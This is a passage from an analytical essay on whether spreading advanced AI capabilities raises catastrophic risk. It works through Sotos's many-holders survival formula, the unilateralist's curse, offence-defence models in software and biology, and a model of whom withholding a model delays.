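Other critics worry more about the remedies. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against catastrophe do more harm than good. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that protecting "humanity" could become the work of a global security elite and extend existing international hierarchies. They add that a threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk may be distant and uncertain, so emergency powers aimed at risks could spread further than anyone wanted. These objections make any plan that depends on total surveillance less attractive, but they don't reduce the danger from many holders.

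### From two holders to 180,000

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) expresses the worry as a formula. John Sotos, a physician, wanted to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations, and suspected that they destroy themselves. In his model, E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation, and P is each one's chance of setting it off in a given year, for any reason, including malice, stupidity and accident. The model assumes that civilisation ends the first time any of them does so.

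A single holder refrains for a year with probability 1 − P. If the holders act independently, all E of them refrain for y years with probability

(1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time:

y = ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.69 / (EP)

The approximation works because ln(1 − P) is very close to −P when P is small. Doubling either the number of holders or the chance that each of them acts therefore halves the median.

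Sotos put E at about two in 2018, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how much biotechnology might raise it, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which 179,765 appeared on five or more articles. These people might be able to exploit a civilisation-ending genetic technique if someone discovered one. Sotos points out that far fewer were engineering organisms, and that some authors publish under more than one name. The figure of 180,000 is a guess at a future E, and nobody has shown that any of these people could end civilisation.

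For each number of holders, the second column of the table shows how small P must be for the group to be as safe as two holders who each have a yearly P of one in 1,000, which gives a median of about 346 years. The third column shows the median if P is one in a million.

| Holders | P needed for a median of about 346 years | Median survival if P is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | about 347,000 years |
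| 100 | 1 in 50,000 | about 6,900 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5 million | 69 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 90 million | 3.9 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 8 months |

The 180,000 holders pose the same risk as the two leaders only if each is about 90,000 times less likely to act, with a P of roughly 1.1 in 100 million. It isn't enough for nearly all of them to be decent people. If each holder had, on average, a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, civilisation would probably be destroyed within four years.

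The figure of one in 1,000 for the two leaders is invented and may be too low. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war, though he notes that some prominent scholars think the danger was always very low. If the chance of war was 50% over 45 years, and any such war would have ended civilisation, each leader's P was about 0.8% a year. The 180,000 holders would then pose the same total risk if each had a P of about one in 12 million a year. That limit is almost eight times higher than the one based on the invented figure, but it is still demanding.

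The calculation can also start from the risk that supporters of diffusion could accept. With the invented numbers used earlier, spreading the capability was worthwhile if it added less than about 0.3% a year to the chance of a catastrophe. Divided among 180,000 holders, that limit is a P of about one in 60 million for each.

Sotos's own examples cover shorter periods. With 10,000 holders and a P of one in ten million, the chance of ruin reaches 1% in ten years, a timescale he compares with how slowly medicine produces new vaccines and antimicrobial drugs. He also imagines hospitals employing a million people to write custom viruses that treat cancer. Keeping the ten-year risk below 1% would then require a P under one in a billion, which he thinks may be impossible given human nature. If the number of holders, E, grows by 1% a year, a median time to ruin of 600 years falls to about 190.

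An earlier model, J. Cooper's from 2013, looks much more hopeful. As Sotos summarises it, the model assumes ten billion people, population growth of 2% a year, and a one in ten million chance each year that any given person releases a germ that kills about half of humanity. Cooper found that extinction, which he defined as fewer than 4,000 survivors, took 8,000 years on average.

But these figures imply about a thousand releases in the first year, so civilisation couldn't be ordinary for most of the 8,000 years. If the number of releases falls along with the population, deaths and births balance at a few hundred thousand people, with a new plague every few decades. Cooper's people last longer than Sotos's civilisation because they can lose half their number and recover, whereas a single attack is final in Sotos's model. If society can recover, a given number of holders is much less likely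 to destroy it permanently, though life between attacks could be dreadful.

### Who counts as a holder

Sotos assumes that every holder is above the catastrophe threshold and has the "full stack", the ability both to make the weapon and to deliver it. He leaves out people who only know how a nuclear bomb works. His model therefore doesn't count against spreading AI to people who are weak in absolute terms. E would stay at two if 180,000 people downloaded a model that couldn't help them cross the threshold.

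The formula doesn't include how far these people are behind the leading developers. In the earlier numerical example, once the closed model crosses the threshold in month 10, E includes the company that owns it and anyone the company lets use it freely. When the open model crosses in month 16, E jumps to include everyone with a copy and the means to act on its advice. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI can already bring a small group anywhere near this point.

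P may change along with E. If Amodei is right that people with long training usually show restraint, an AI that gave untrained people the same skill would raise both the number of holders and the average P.

### Testing the other assumptions

Sotos treats P as the same for everyone, and claims that letting it vary between people while keeping the same average can only lower the chance of survival. This is true if the average describes the actual holders. Suppose P averages one in 180,000 across 180,000 people. If everyone is equally dangerous, civilisation has a 37% chance of surviving the year. If one person is certain to act and the rest are harmless, it has no chance. The effect is small when no individual is that dangerous. With an average of one in a million across the same group, the yearly chance of survival is 83.5% if everyone poses the same risk, and 82% if one person poses all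 of it.

Supervision is also more valuable when some people are much more dangerous than others, which Sotos doesn't discuss. If one person posed all the risk, a company or government could remove it by finding that person and cutting off their access, whereas if everyone were equally dangerous, it could reduce the risk only by cutting off a large share of all users. A provider can ban the customers it recognises as most dangerous, but nobody can ban someone who has downloaded the model.

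Sotos's claim fails when the spread in P reflects uncertainty about a single value that everyone shares. Suppose 180,000 holders each have a P of exactly one in a million. The chance of surviving twenty years is then 2.7%. If everyone's P is instead equally likely to be one in 100 million or 199 in 100 million, the average is still one in a million, but the chance of surviving twenty years rises to 48%. That is the average of 96% in the safe case and under 0.1% in the dangerous one. Uncertainty about human nature is therefore a reason to distrust confident predictions of ruin within a few years, but it offers little comfort, because the 48% comes almost entirely from the chance that the safe case is true.

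The holders also may not act independently. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the probabilities of avoiding different disasters when the disasters share causes, and the same applies to people who share a sect or a grievance. With 180,000 holders and a P of one in a million, the model gives an expected 0.18 triggers a year. If these came in groups of ten, there would be only 0.018 groups a year. Since one trigger is enough to end civilisation, the median survival time would then depend on the number of groups, and would rise from under four years to about 38.

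Clustering has the opposite effect with city-destroying weapons. At the same rate, independent attackers would destroy one city every five or six years, which leaves time to respond, but a group of ten attacking together could overwhelm the response. Bostrom expects the first attack to inspire others, so clustering may be likely with these weapons, where it does the most harm.

P may also depend on the remedies. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by Ćirković, argues that the apocalyptic residual can grow because totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance creates more people who want to destroy everything, which then justifies more surveillance.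 His evidence is a novel and the general literature on totalitarianism, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, if harsh control of the few or the many raises P, that offsets some of the safety it provides.

The model represents defence only as a lower E and assumes that a weapon never fails once triggered. Defences that stop a fixed share of attempts are easy to add to the model. With 180,000 holders, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of triggering a weapon, defences would have to stop 98.9% of attempts to restore the median time to catastrophe to 346 years. That might be possible against some weapons, depending on how much defenders invest.

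Sotos doubts that a defence against biological attacks would last. There could be a long series of different attacks, each needing its own remedy. A remedy must also be tested, manufactured and given to billions of people before the disease takes hold, and the authorities have to decide in time to use it. These are good reasons to expect gaps in the defence, but Sotos admits they are speculative.

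### The unilateralist's curse

A large number of decision-makers is dangerous even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates the action's value to the world, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. One overly optimistic member is therefore enough to cause a harmful action. The larger the group, the further its highest estimate tends to be above the true value, even if the members' estimates are unbiased on average.

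Suppose that several developers could each publish the same AI model, that publishing it would have a true value of −1, and that their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking publication beneficial. With N developers, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.841^N

The chance of a mistaken release is 29% with two developers, just under 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten. The unilateralist's curse is therefore already severe among the handful of companies able to train a leading model, and limiting AI to those companies does not remove it. In 2026, Anthropic kept its hacking-capable model closed, but Z.ai published a similar one, making the capability available to everyone. The companies also had different commercial interests, which the mathematical model leaves out. If developers rely on the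 same tests and arguments, they will make similar errors, and the chance of a mistaken release will be closer to that of a single developer.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, demand a higher estimate before acting alone, or defer to the group. If the five developers in the example followed a majority vote, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 58% to about 3%. But if all five had to agree and release had a true value of +1, at least one would wrongly veto it 58% of the time. An approval system for AI models can therefore be too strict as well as too loose, depending on how many reviewers can veto a release.

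*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on history to argue that the curse is mostly a good thing. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice might not have improved the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have kept quiet if he had deferred to the colleagues who had seen the same documents. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that earlier societies were so deferential that a bias towards acting alone may have done them good.

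Another problem with judging from history is that nobody would be alive to record a unilateral act that ended civilisation. The record can therefore show that mavericks are useful on ordinary questions, but it provides little evidence about irreversible ones.

### Many small attacks and one large one

In Sotos's model a holder either ends civilisation or does nothing, whereas real attacks come in all sizes, and most are small. *The Search for signals of technological activities in the galaxy* (2010) reports that deaths from violence follow a single pattern across seven orders of magnitude, from individual deaths in terrorist attacks to the toll of the Second World War. The paper attributes this to *self-organised criticality*, in which the same process produces many small events and occasional huge ones (a heavy-tailed distribution). For example, grains falling on a sandpile set off slides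 of every size.

Whether small or large attacks do more total harm depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. Suppose attacks kill 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 people, and one attack kills 10,000.

| An attack ten times as deadly is | Attacks that kill 10 people | Deaths in all attacks | Share of deaths from the single largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times rarer | 125 | 18,750 | 53% |
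| 10 times rarer | 1,000 | 40,000 | 25% |
| 20 times rarer | 8,000 | 150,000 | 7% |

In the first row, the largest attack causes more than half the deaths. When the tail is this heavy, an average from a short record, which may not include the largest attack, is unreliable, and a median is worse. Scott Alexander takes some comfort in the median bioterrorist attack killing nobody, but the median could be zero in any of these rows. In the last row, by contrast, ordinary attacks do most of the harm, so a society that spent everything on preventing the largest attack would neglect most of the victims.

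Even in the last row, a catastrophe might deserve more weight than its share of the deaths, because people can recover from 8,000 small attacks but, by definition, not from an irreversible catastrophe. If AI made all attacks somewhat more frequent without making the worst ones any worse, the damage could be large and still be worth accepting to avoid permanent domination. That reasoning would not apply if AI extended the tail past the catastrophe threshold.

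The 2010 paper goes further and concludes that humanity could annihilate itself within the next few centuries. This extrapolates the pattern well beyond the data, since killing everyone would take about a hundred times as many deaths as the Second World War. The pattern also combines terrorist attacks by small groups, at the lower end, with a world war fought by states with armies and factories, at the upper end. Fitting a smooth curve to both is not evidence that a small group could kill as many people as a state. If anything, the largest death tolls in the record are a reason to worry about powerful actors.

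## Models of attack and defence

Sotos assumes that a weapon never fails once triggered. Real attackers have to get past defenders, and when a developer publishes an AI model, defenders get it too. Altman's hope that many AIs would keep a Dr. Evil in check depends on defenders gaining at least as much from published models as attackers do. Several mathematical models describe what happens when both sides improve together.

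### Two ways to measure the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a *contest success function*, a type of formula that economists use to study conflict. It gives the success an attacker can expect, given what each side invests:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is a measure of success, such as the territory an army captures or the number of software flaws a hacker can exploit. Investment can mean money, troops or hours of searching.

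They derive two measures of the offence-defence balance from this function. *Ratio-for-success* is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that lets the attacker expect a chosen level of success. If a company spends $6 million on security and a gang needs $2 million to expect to get in, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means an easier attack. *Success-from-a-ratio* is the level of success the attacker can expect at a given ratio of the two sides' spending, for example when they spend equal amounts.

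Earlier writers often treated the balance as a constant, so that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million just overcomes $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe let it change with the amount invested. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. They suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, because cost was part of the reason its fortified Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border.

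### Offence gains first, defence later

Their software model concerns *zero-days*, flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. A program has N flaws, nobody adds new ones, and the two sides search independently, each finding one flaw on average per unit of effort. Until one side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold

E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

zero-days, which is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. For a program with ten flaws, this gives:

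| Effort by each side | Zero-days the attacker expects | Effort the attacker would need to expect one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *gap exploitation*. At first, more searching by both sides gives the attacker more usable flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds, which is called *defensive saturation*.

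Their model of a ground invasion behaves the same way. In one version, the attacker can strike at any of ten points, needs twice the defender's strength to break through at a point, and can fit at most one unit of troops there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends its whole unit against a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through after losses. With three units each, 1.2 get through. With five each, the defender has half a unit at every point, and the attacker can't fit enough troops at any of them to break through.

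The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate both effects. The Allies deceived the Germans into guarding many possible landing sites, then concentrated their own troops on five beaches, one of which was already congested. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended every plausible site, and the Allies would have had little room to land more men.

An AI model that makes flaws easier to find has the same effect as more searching by everyone who uses it. Publishing the model could therefore help either attackers or defenders, depending on how thoroughly the defenders were already searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated searching to favour attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, other things being equal.

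### Where saturation fails

Four conditions together guarantee this pattern: (1) fully protecting a weak point stops attacks there; (2) the defender can fully protect every weak point; (3) at some lower level of investment in defence, the attacker can get through somewhere; and (4) the attack as a whole succeeds if it gets through at any point and fails otherwise.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about protecting every point. In a simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe cite, the expected number of hits on a ship is

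E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A and D are the numbers of missiles and interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits. If P is 80% and Q is 100%, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. A solid wall of interceptors would stop everything, but interceptors packed that closely would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might manage it, because they can hover and coordinate. The missile case is a warning about any defence that only ever stops a fixed share of attacks, since matching every extra attack with an extra unit of defence still lets the damage grow.

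Software defence can also fail to reach saturation if new flaws keep appearing. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that defenders will eventually block every attack on a finite list if their testing always has some chance of finding each remaining attack, their repairs work, and later updates don't undo those repairs. If the list grows without end, they can still block each particular attack eventually, but at every moment there may be an unblocked attack that a patient attacker could use. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to increase the amount and complexity of the software defenders must protect. The long-run advantage for defence therefore depends on finding flaws faster than AI helps people write them.

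### Ten flaws and many attackers

An invented example, separate from Garfinkel and Dafoe's, gives the chance of a break-in instead of the expected number of flaws. A program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability x. The chance that the attacker holds at least one flaw the defender has missed is

1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^10

This is 61% when x is 0.1, 94% at 0.5, 61% again at 0.9 and 9.5% at 0.99. If a new AI model takes both sides from finding 10% of the flaws to finding 90%, the defender is no safer than before and has been through a more dangerous period. The program becomes much safer only when both sides find nearly all the flaws.

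Diffusion also increases the number of attackers. The next table shows the chance that at least one of them can get in, if they search independently.

| Attackers | Defender finds 90%, each attacker 50% | Defender finds 90%, each attacker 10% | Defender finds 99%, each attacker 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 49% | 10% |
| 100 | 65% | 65% | 10% |

Going from one attacker to ten raises the risk in the first case from 40% to about 65%, but another ninety add almost nothing. The risk cannot go higher because 65% is the chance that the defender missed at least one flaw. This supports diffusion where capable attackers are already numerous, since adding more raises the risk very little, while a tool that helps the defender find 99% of the flaws instead of 90% cuts it from 65% to 10%.

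The middle column shows a problem for a strategy that relies on attackers being weaker than the defender. These attackers are far less capable than the defender, yet ten of them together are more dangerous than one attacker who finds half the flaws, and a hundred reach the same ceiling. The ceiling limits the chance that at least one attacker can get in, but not the number who can. In the first case, four out of ten attackers are expected to have a usable flaw, or about 400 out of 1,000. If any of them could cause a catastrophe by using it, the chance that at least one wants to do so keeps rising with their number, as in Sotos's formula.

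These results assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent. Lohn imagines a defender that fixes a million weaknesses and an attacker that finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker needs just one weakness that the defender missed. But if the defender finds everything the attacker finds, the attacker has no weakness left to exploit, and the risk in the invented example would be zero in every cell of the table.

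Publishing a model might increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find, because defenders can run the same model on their own software and fix what it finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe also think that highly optimised tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which would help defenders. But the overlap will be incomplete if attackers retrain the model privately or if it finds different flaws each time it runs. The overlap also helps only defenders who search before attackers do and finish their repairs, so the timing of each side's access to the model matters a great deal.

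### Layers of defence

A flaw doesn't always give an attacker everything, because there may be a firewall, a password check and an alarm behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a target with n layers of defence, each of which fails with probability p. If N attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through every layer is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

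With ten layers of defence that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of five attempts succeeds is about 0.1%. Each additional layer offsets a 2.3-fold increase in attempts, so about three layers offset a tenfold increase. Lohn concludes that small improvements in defence can compensate for exponential increases in attacks.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a layer they have broken stays broken for them until the defender notices the attack and repairs everything. If each layer takes about 20 attempts to break and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, 15 layers keep the chance of any breach by 100,000 such attackers below 5%. Doubling the layers to 30 reduces that chance to around one in 100 million.

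This is the best mathematical case that a defender can withstand many independent attackers, but going from five attempts to five million would take about 17 more weak layers, and Lohn acknowledges that layers cost money and annoy users. The layers also have to fail independently. If an attacker can switch off ten of them with one stolen administrator's password, those ten count as a single layer.

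The calculation is also for a single target. If each of 1,000 organisations has only a 0.1% chance of being breached, a criminal who would take a ransom from any of them still has a 63% chance of breaching at least one. Diffusion may therefore leave a well-defended nuclear plant safe while making ordinary crime worse.

### AI on both sides of cyber conflict

Lohn's 2025 review collects nine arguments that favour attackers in cyber conflict and nine that favour defenders, and finds no single answer to which side AI will help. Defenders outnumber attackers and share what they learn more freely, since attackers who share risk revealing their methods. Expert AI would help small organisations most, since large companies already employ skilled security teams. But defenders have to keep their systems running, and often take much longer to install a patch than to write one.

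Many of these benefits don't require diffusion. A small hospital, for example, could check its settings with a hosted model. Published weights matter more to a defender who can't send confidential code to another company, or whose provider refuses legitimate security work because it looks like hacking.

The advantage also depends on whether one looks at a single organisation or the whole internet. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) argues that attackers have long had the advantage across the whole system because so many organisations use the same software. For example, a flaw in the logging component log4j affected hundreds of millions of devices. One fix can protect just as many, so Healey favours automatic updates and other defences that work at scale. In research Healey cites, defenders gained the advantage for a while after a patch came out,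 but attackers eventually regained it as organisations put less effort into installing the patch.

Several papers from 2026 expect attackers to benefit first. According to research cited in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), hiding a vulnerability in a proposed software fix costs about a thousandth as much as defending against such attacks. The paper acknowledges that defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run, though attackers can manipulate that AI too. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) also cites work predicting that attackers will gain more, but it proposes giving defenders offensive agents to find out which flaws an attacker would really use. This supports wide access for defenders, whether or not model weights are public.

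Finding flaws may soon stop being the hard part. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the new bottleneck is checking reports, writing repairs and shipping them, especially in open-source projects, where AI can increase the number of reports but not the number of volunteers who handle them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, so their formula overstates the defender's safety if the repair takes months.

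*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) includes the delay before a flaw is patched. In its main model, each unpatched flaw draws a growing number of attackers, while the defender has to find the flaw and then wait for a free slot to patch it. The average number of break-ins per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' net growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders find flaws and their spare patching capacity.

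Equal improvements to attack and defence can leave the defender worse off. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each attacker draws in others at a rate of three a month and leaves at a rate of two, so the net growth rate is one. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of two a month, which is faster than that growth and keeps the average number of break-ins finite. If AI triples both recruitment and discovery but attackers leave no faster, growth rises to seven and discovery only to six. The average in the model is then infinite, because a few flaws stay open for an unusually long time. Real attackers are finite in number and lose interest, so the actual result would be a very large number of break-ins, mostly through neglected flaws.

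### Has the balance ever changed much?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will upset the balance between attack and defence, because earlier technological revolutions didn't. He points out that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied enormously between 1400 and 2013, but had almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok suggests that this is because attackers need defences too, an invader to hold the land it takes and a hacker to keep other hackers out.

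Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths don't measure the balance, because strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. O'Keefe added that a temporary advantage is enough to destroy a society permanently, and that the worst wars have killed a larger share of humanity since 1600. That increase could partly reflect more countries fighting at once rather than deadlier weapons. A military analysis from NDU Press (2021) also disputes the premise, describing a balance that has shifted constantly with social, economic and political change.

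Tabarrok's explanation doesn't cover the people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. Someone willing to die in an attack has no conquered land to hold and no need for protection against the same weapon. The record is good evidence that states and criminals adapt to one another, but it is weak evidence about attackers who don't care what happens next.

In a later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, Tabarrok argues that defenders respond to new threats by spending more. Accurate rifles made it easier to kill an American president from a distance, so the Secret Service bought an armoured car and put the president behind bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any protection that cost less than the carrier. This is a sound reason not to predict the damage from a new weapon without considering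 how defenders will respond. The argument is weaker when the first attack comes before the protection, or when the potential victims are millions of people who can't each afford comparable protection.

A greater offensive advantage isn't always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2021) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much stronger, because keeping the peace takes little military spending. They do worst when offence has an intermediate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy spending and any war is long and destructive. If offence is overwhelming, war is likely, but it is short, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against. The state of Qin, for example, conquered the rest of China in nine years, ending more than two centuries of war in 221 BC.

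This result does little to support the case for diffusion. Welfare recovers when the offensive advantage is extreme because one state eliminates the other, which is the domination that supporters of diffusion want to prevent. The model also leaves out small groups and weapons that could kill everyone, so a quick war is never a catastrophe for the winner. Bressler and colleagues urge caution, noting that leaders have often expected swift victories and got years of attrition.

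### Why biology may differ from software

A stronger defence against one kind of attack can make another kind more attractive. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt 1* describes an imaginary country that seals its borders against invasion. Its neighbour has a contagious biological weapon but had never dared to use it for fear that the disease would spread back, and the sealed border removes that fear. So even if AI helps defenders in software, the balance between attack and defence needs a separate analysis for disease.

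Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions help show how these differ from attacks on software. In software, a tool that finds a flaw may also help write the repair, and the owner can copy the repair to a million machines at almost no cost. Finding out how a virus could infect people doesn't produce a vaccine or deliver it to them. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, a record at the time. An outbreak that began with 100 cases and doubled every week would pass 100 million in twenty weeks if nothing slowed it. AI could shorten the design of a vaccine to days, but the later steps that worried Sotos would remain.

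Defenders also can't redesign the human body. Lohn lists control of the terrain among the main advantages of defence in cyberspace, because the owner of a network can rearrange it, disconnect parts of it or keep a backup. People can isolate themselves for a time, with great hardship, but there is no equivalent of a backup for those who die.

A new virus is also harder to detect than a network breach. A company can record almost everything that happens on its network, though it may not look at the records. Healey reports that nearly 70% of breaches took months or longer to detect in 2016, and that by 2020 a similar share were discovered within days, probably because ransomware attackers make themselves known to their victims. Most people carry no sensor for a new virus. They may infect others before they feel ill, and the first patients may seem to have an ordinary fever.

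Some differences favour the biological defender. A hacker can try an attack thousands of times and learn at once whether it worked, whereas someone developing a pathogen can't easily test how it spreads among people without starting an outbreak. A hacker may also need only one unpatched machine, but a population can stop an outbreak from growing without making everyone immune. If each patient would infect three others, two-thirds of people need to be immune. If each would infect ten, the share rises to 90%.

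Saturation might also be possible without knowing the pathogen in advance. Cleaner indoor air and good masks work against many airborne diseases at once, including ones that nobody has made yet, but they have to be in place before the attack.

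## Models of who is delayed when a capability is withheld

Defences take time to put in place, and developers that withhold a model usually say they are giving defenders that time. Withholding helps only if it delays attackers more than defenders. A foreign intelligence agency that can't download a model may steal the weights or train its own version, while a small hospital goes without. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out mathematically when this imbalance makes withholding a mistake.

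### Three groups and four policies

A laboratory has trained a model useful for both attack and defence. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for other routes to the capability if the laboratory refuses them. *Opportunistic adversaries* act mainly when access is cheap and easy. *Distributed defenders* are the many companies, public bodies and volunteers who protect their own systems. The laboratory can choose among four policies.

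| Policy | Who gets the model |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Customers of a hosted service or approved users. The weights stay private. |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders immediately, then everyone, as safeguarded open weights. |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone immediately, with default refusals that skilled users can remove. |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone immediately, with few such refusals. |

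A *substitute* is another route to the withheld capability. Commey lists theft, leaks, independent development, a rival's release, accounts bought through intermediaries, and *distillation*, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate λ, so its chance of having one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

and its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

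A group's rate of gaining a capability is the sum of the rates for each independent route. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal group's rate of 0.95 a year consists of 0.20 for theft, 0.30 for resold accounts and 0.45 for a rival's open release. A provider that stopped all resale would cut the total to 0.65 and lengthen the average wait from 13 months to 18. These rates therefore depend partly on how well developers guard their models and on whether their rivals release models openly.

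### What release adds to each group

Commey first measures how much access each group has under restriction, giving less weight to later years through a discount rate ρ. The total, in discounted years, is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

At a discount rate ρ of 0.35, restriction gives sophisticated adversaries 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. Discounted access rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster (Proposition 1).

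Proposition 2 concerns a single date. Publishing the model gives a group the capability for certain, but the group might have had a substitute by then anyway. The release therefore adds

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. If q is 1 for everyone, the baseline rates give these figures:

| Group | Has a substitute after one year | Release adds, at one year | Release adds, at three years |
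|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39% | 6% |
| Distributed defenders | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| Opportunistic adversaries | About 0% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Release adds more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries because defenders are slower to find substitutes. If the substitution rates were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release would add 82% to the adversaries and 22% to the defenders. Adversaries can also gain more if the model is more useful for attack. Commey's baseline sets q at 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, so release adds more to the adversaries at any date within about seven months.

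The opportunists can reverse the ranking of policies even if they do little harm per unit of capability. Commey multiplies each group's gain by the harm that a unit of capability causes or prevents, and adds an irreversibility term for losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights. Suppose a unit of capability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause. The defenders' advantage at one year is then 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. Opportunists who do 12% as much harm per unit as the sophisticated adversaries would cancel that advantage, even if the irreversibility term were zero.

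But opportunists sometimes have substitutes too, because a rival's open release reaches them on the same day as everyone else. At the invented rate of 0.45 for that route, publishing a model would add 64% to their capability at one year instead of nearly 100%. When OpenAI assessed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025, other leading open-weight models did about as well on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. On that measure, the release added little to what opportunists could already download.

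### "They will get it anyway"

Controlled access prevents the most harm when sophisticated adversaries have no substitute at all, so anything that speeds up their search favours release. Proposition 3 gives the rate at which release becomes better, assuming that harm is proportional to capability. Let θ be the advantage of control when these adversaries never find a substitute, as a fraction of the harm they would do with the model. The tipping point is

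λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.5, release is better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than 2.9 years on average. That threshold falls to about eleven months if θ is 0.75 and about four months if θ is 0.9. If θ is 1 or more, control is better however quickly adversaries would find a substitute. Widespread opportunistic misuse or a large irreversible loss can push θ that high. Publishing a capability can therefore be wrong even if serious attackers will get it anyway.

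The argument for release works better when the main danger is a state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the model then does not weaken that state, and its only benefits are less opportunistic misuse and fewer lasting losses. Commey weighs these benefits against the protection that defenders could have built with the model.

### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window protects the selected defenders only once they have used the model to fix their systems. Let μ be the yearly rate at which they finish and τ the length of the window in years. Proposition 5 gives the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release:

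μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the rate for sophisticated adversaries. The middle two columns below use the baseline of 0.95, and the last uses 4, which means an average wait of three months.

| Length of window | Defenders need 5 months on average | Defenders need 2 years | Defenders need 2 years, adversaries 3 months |
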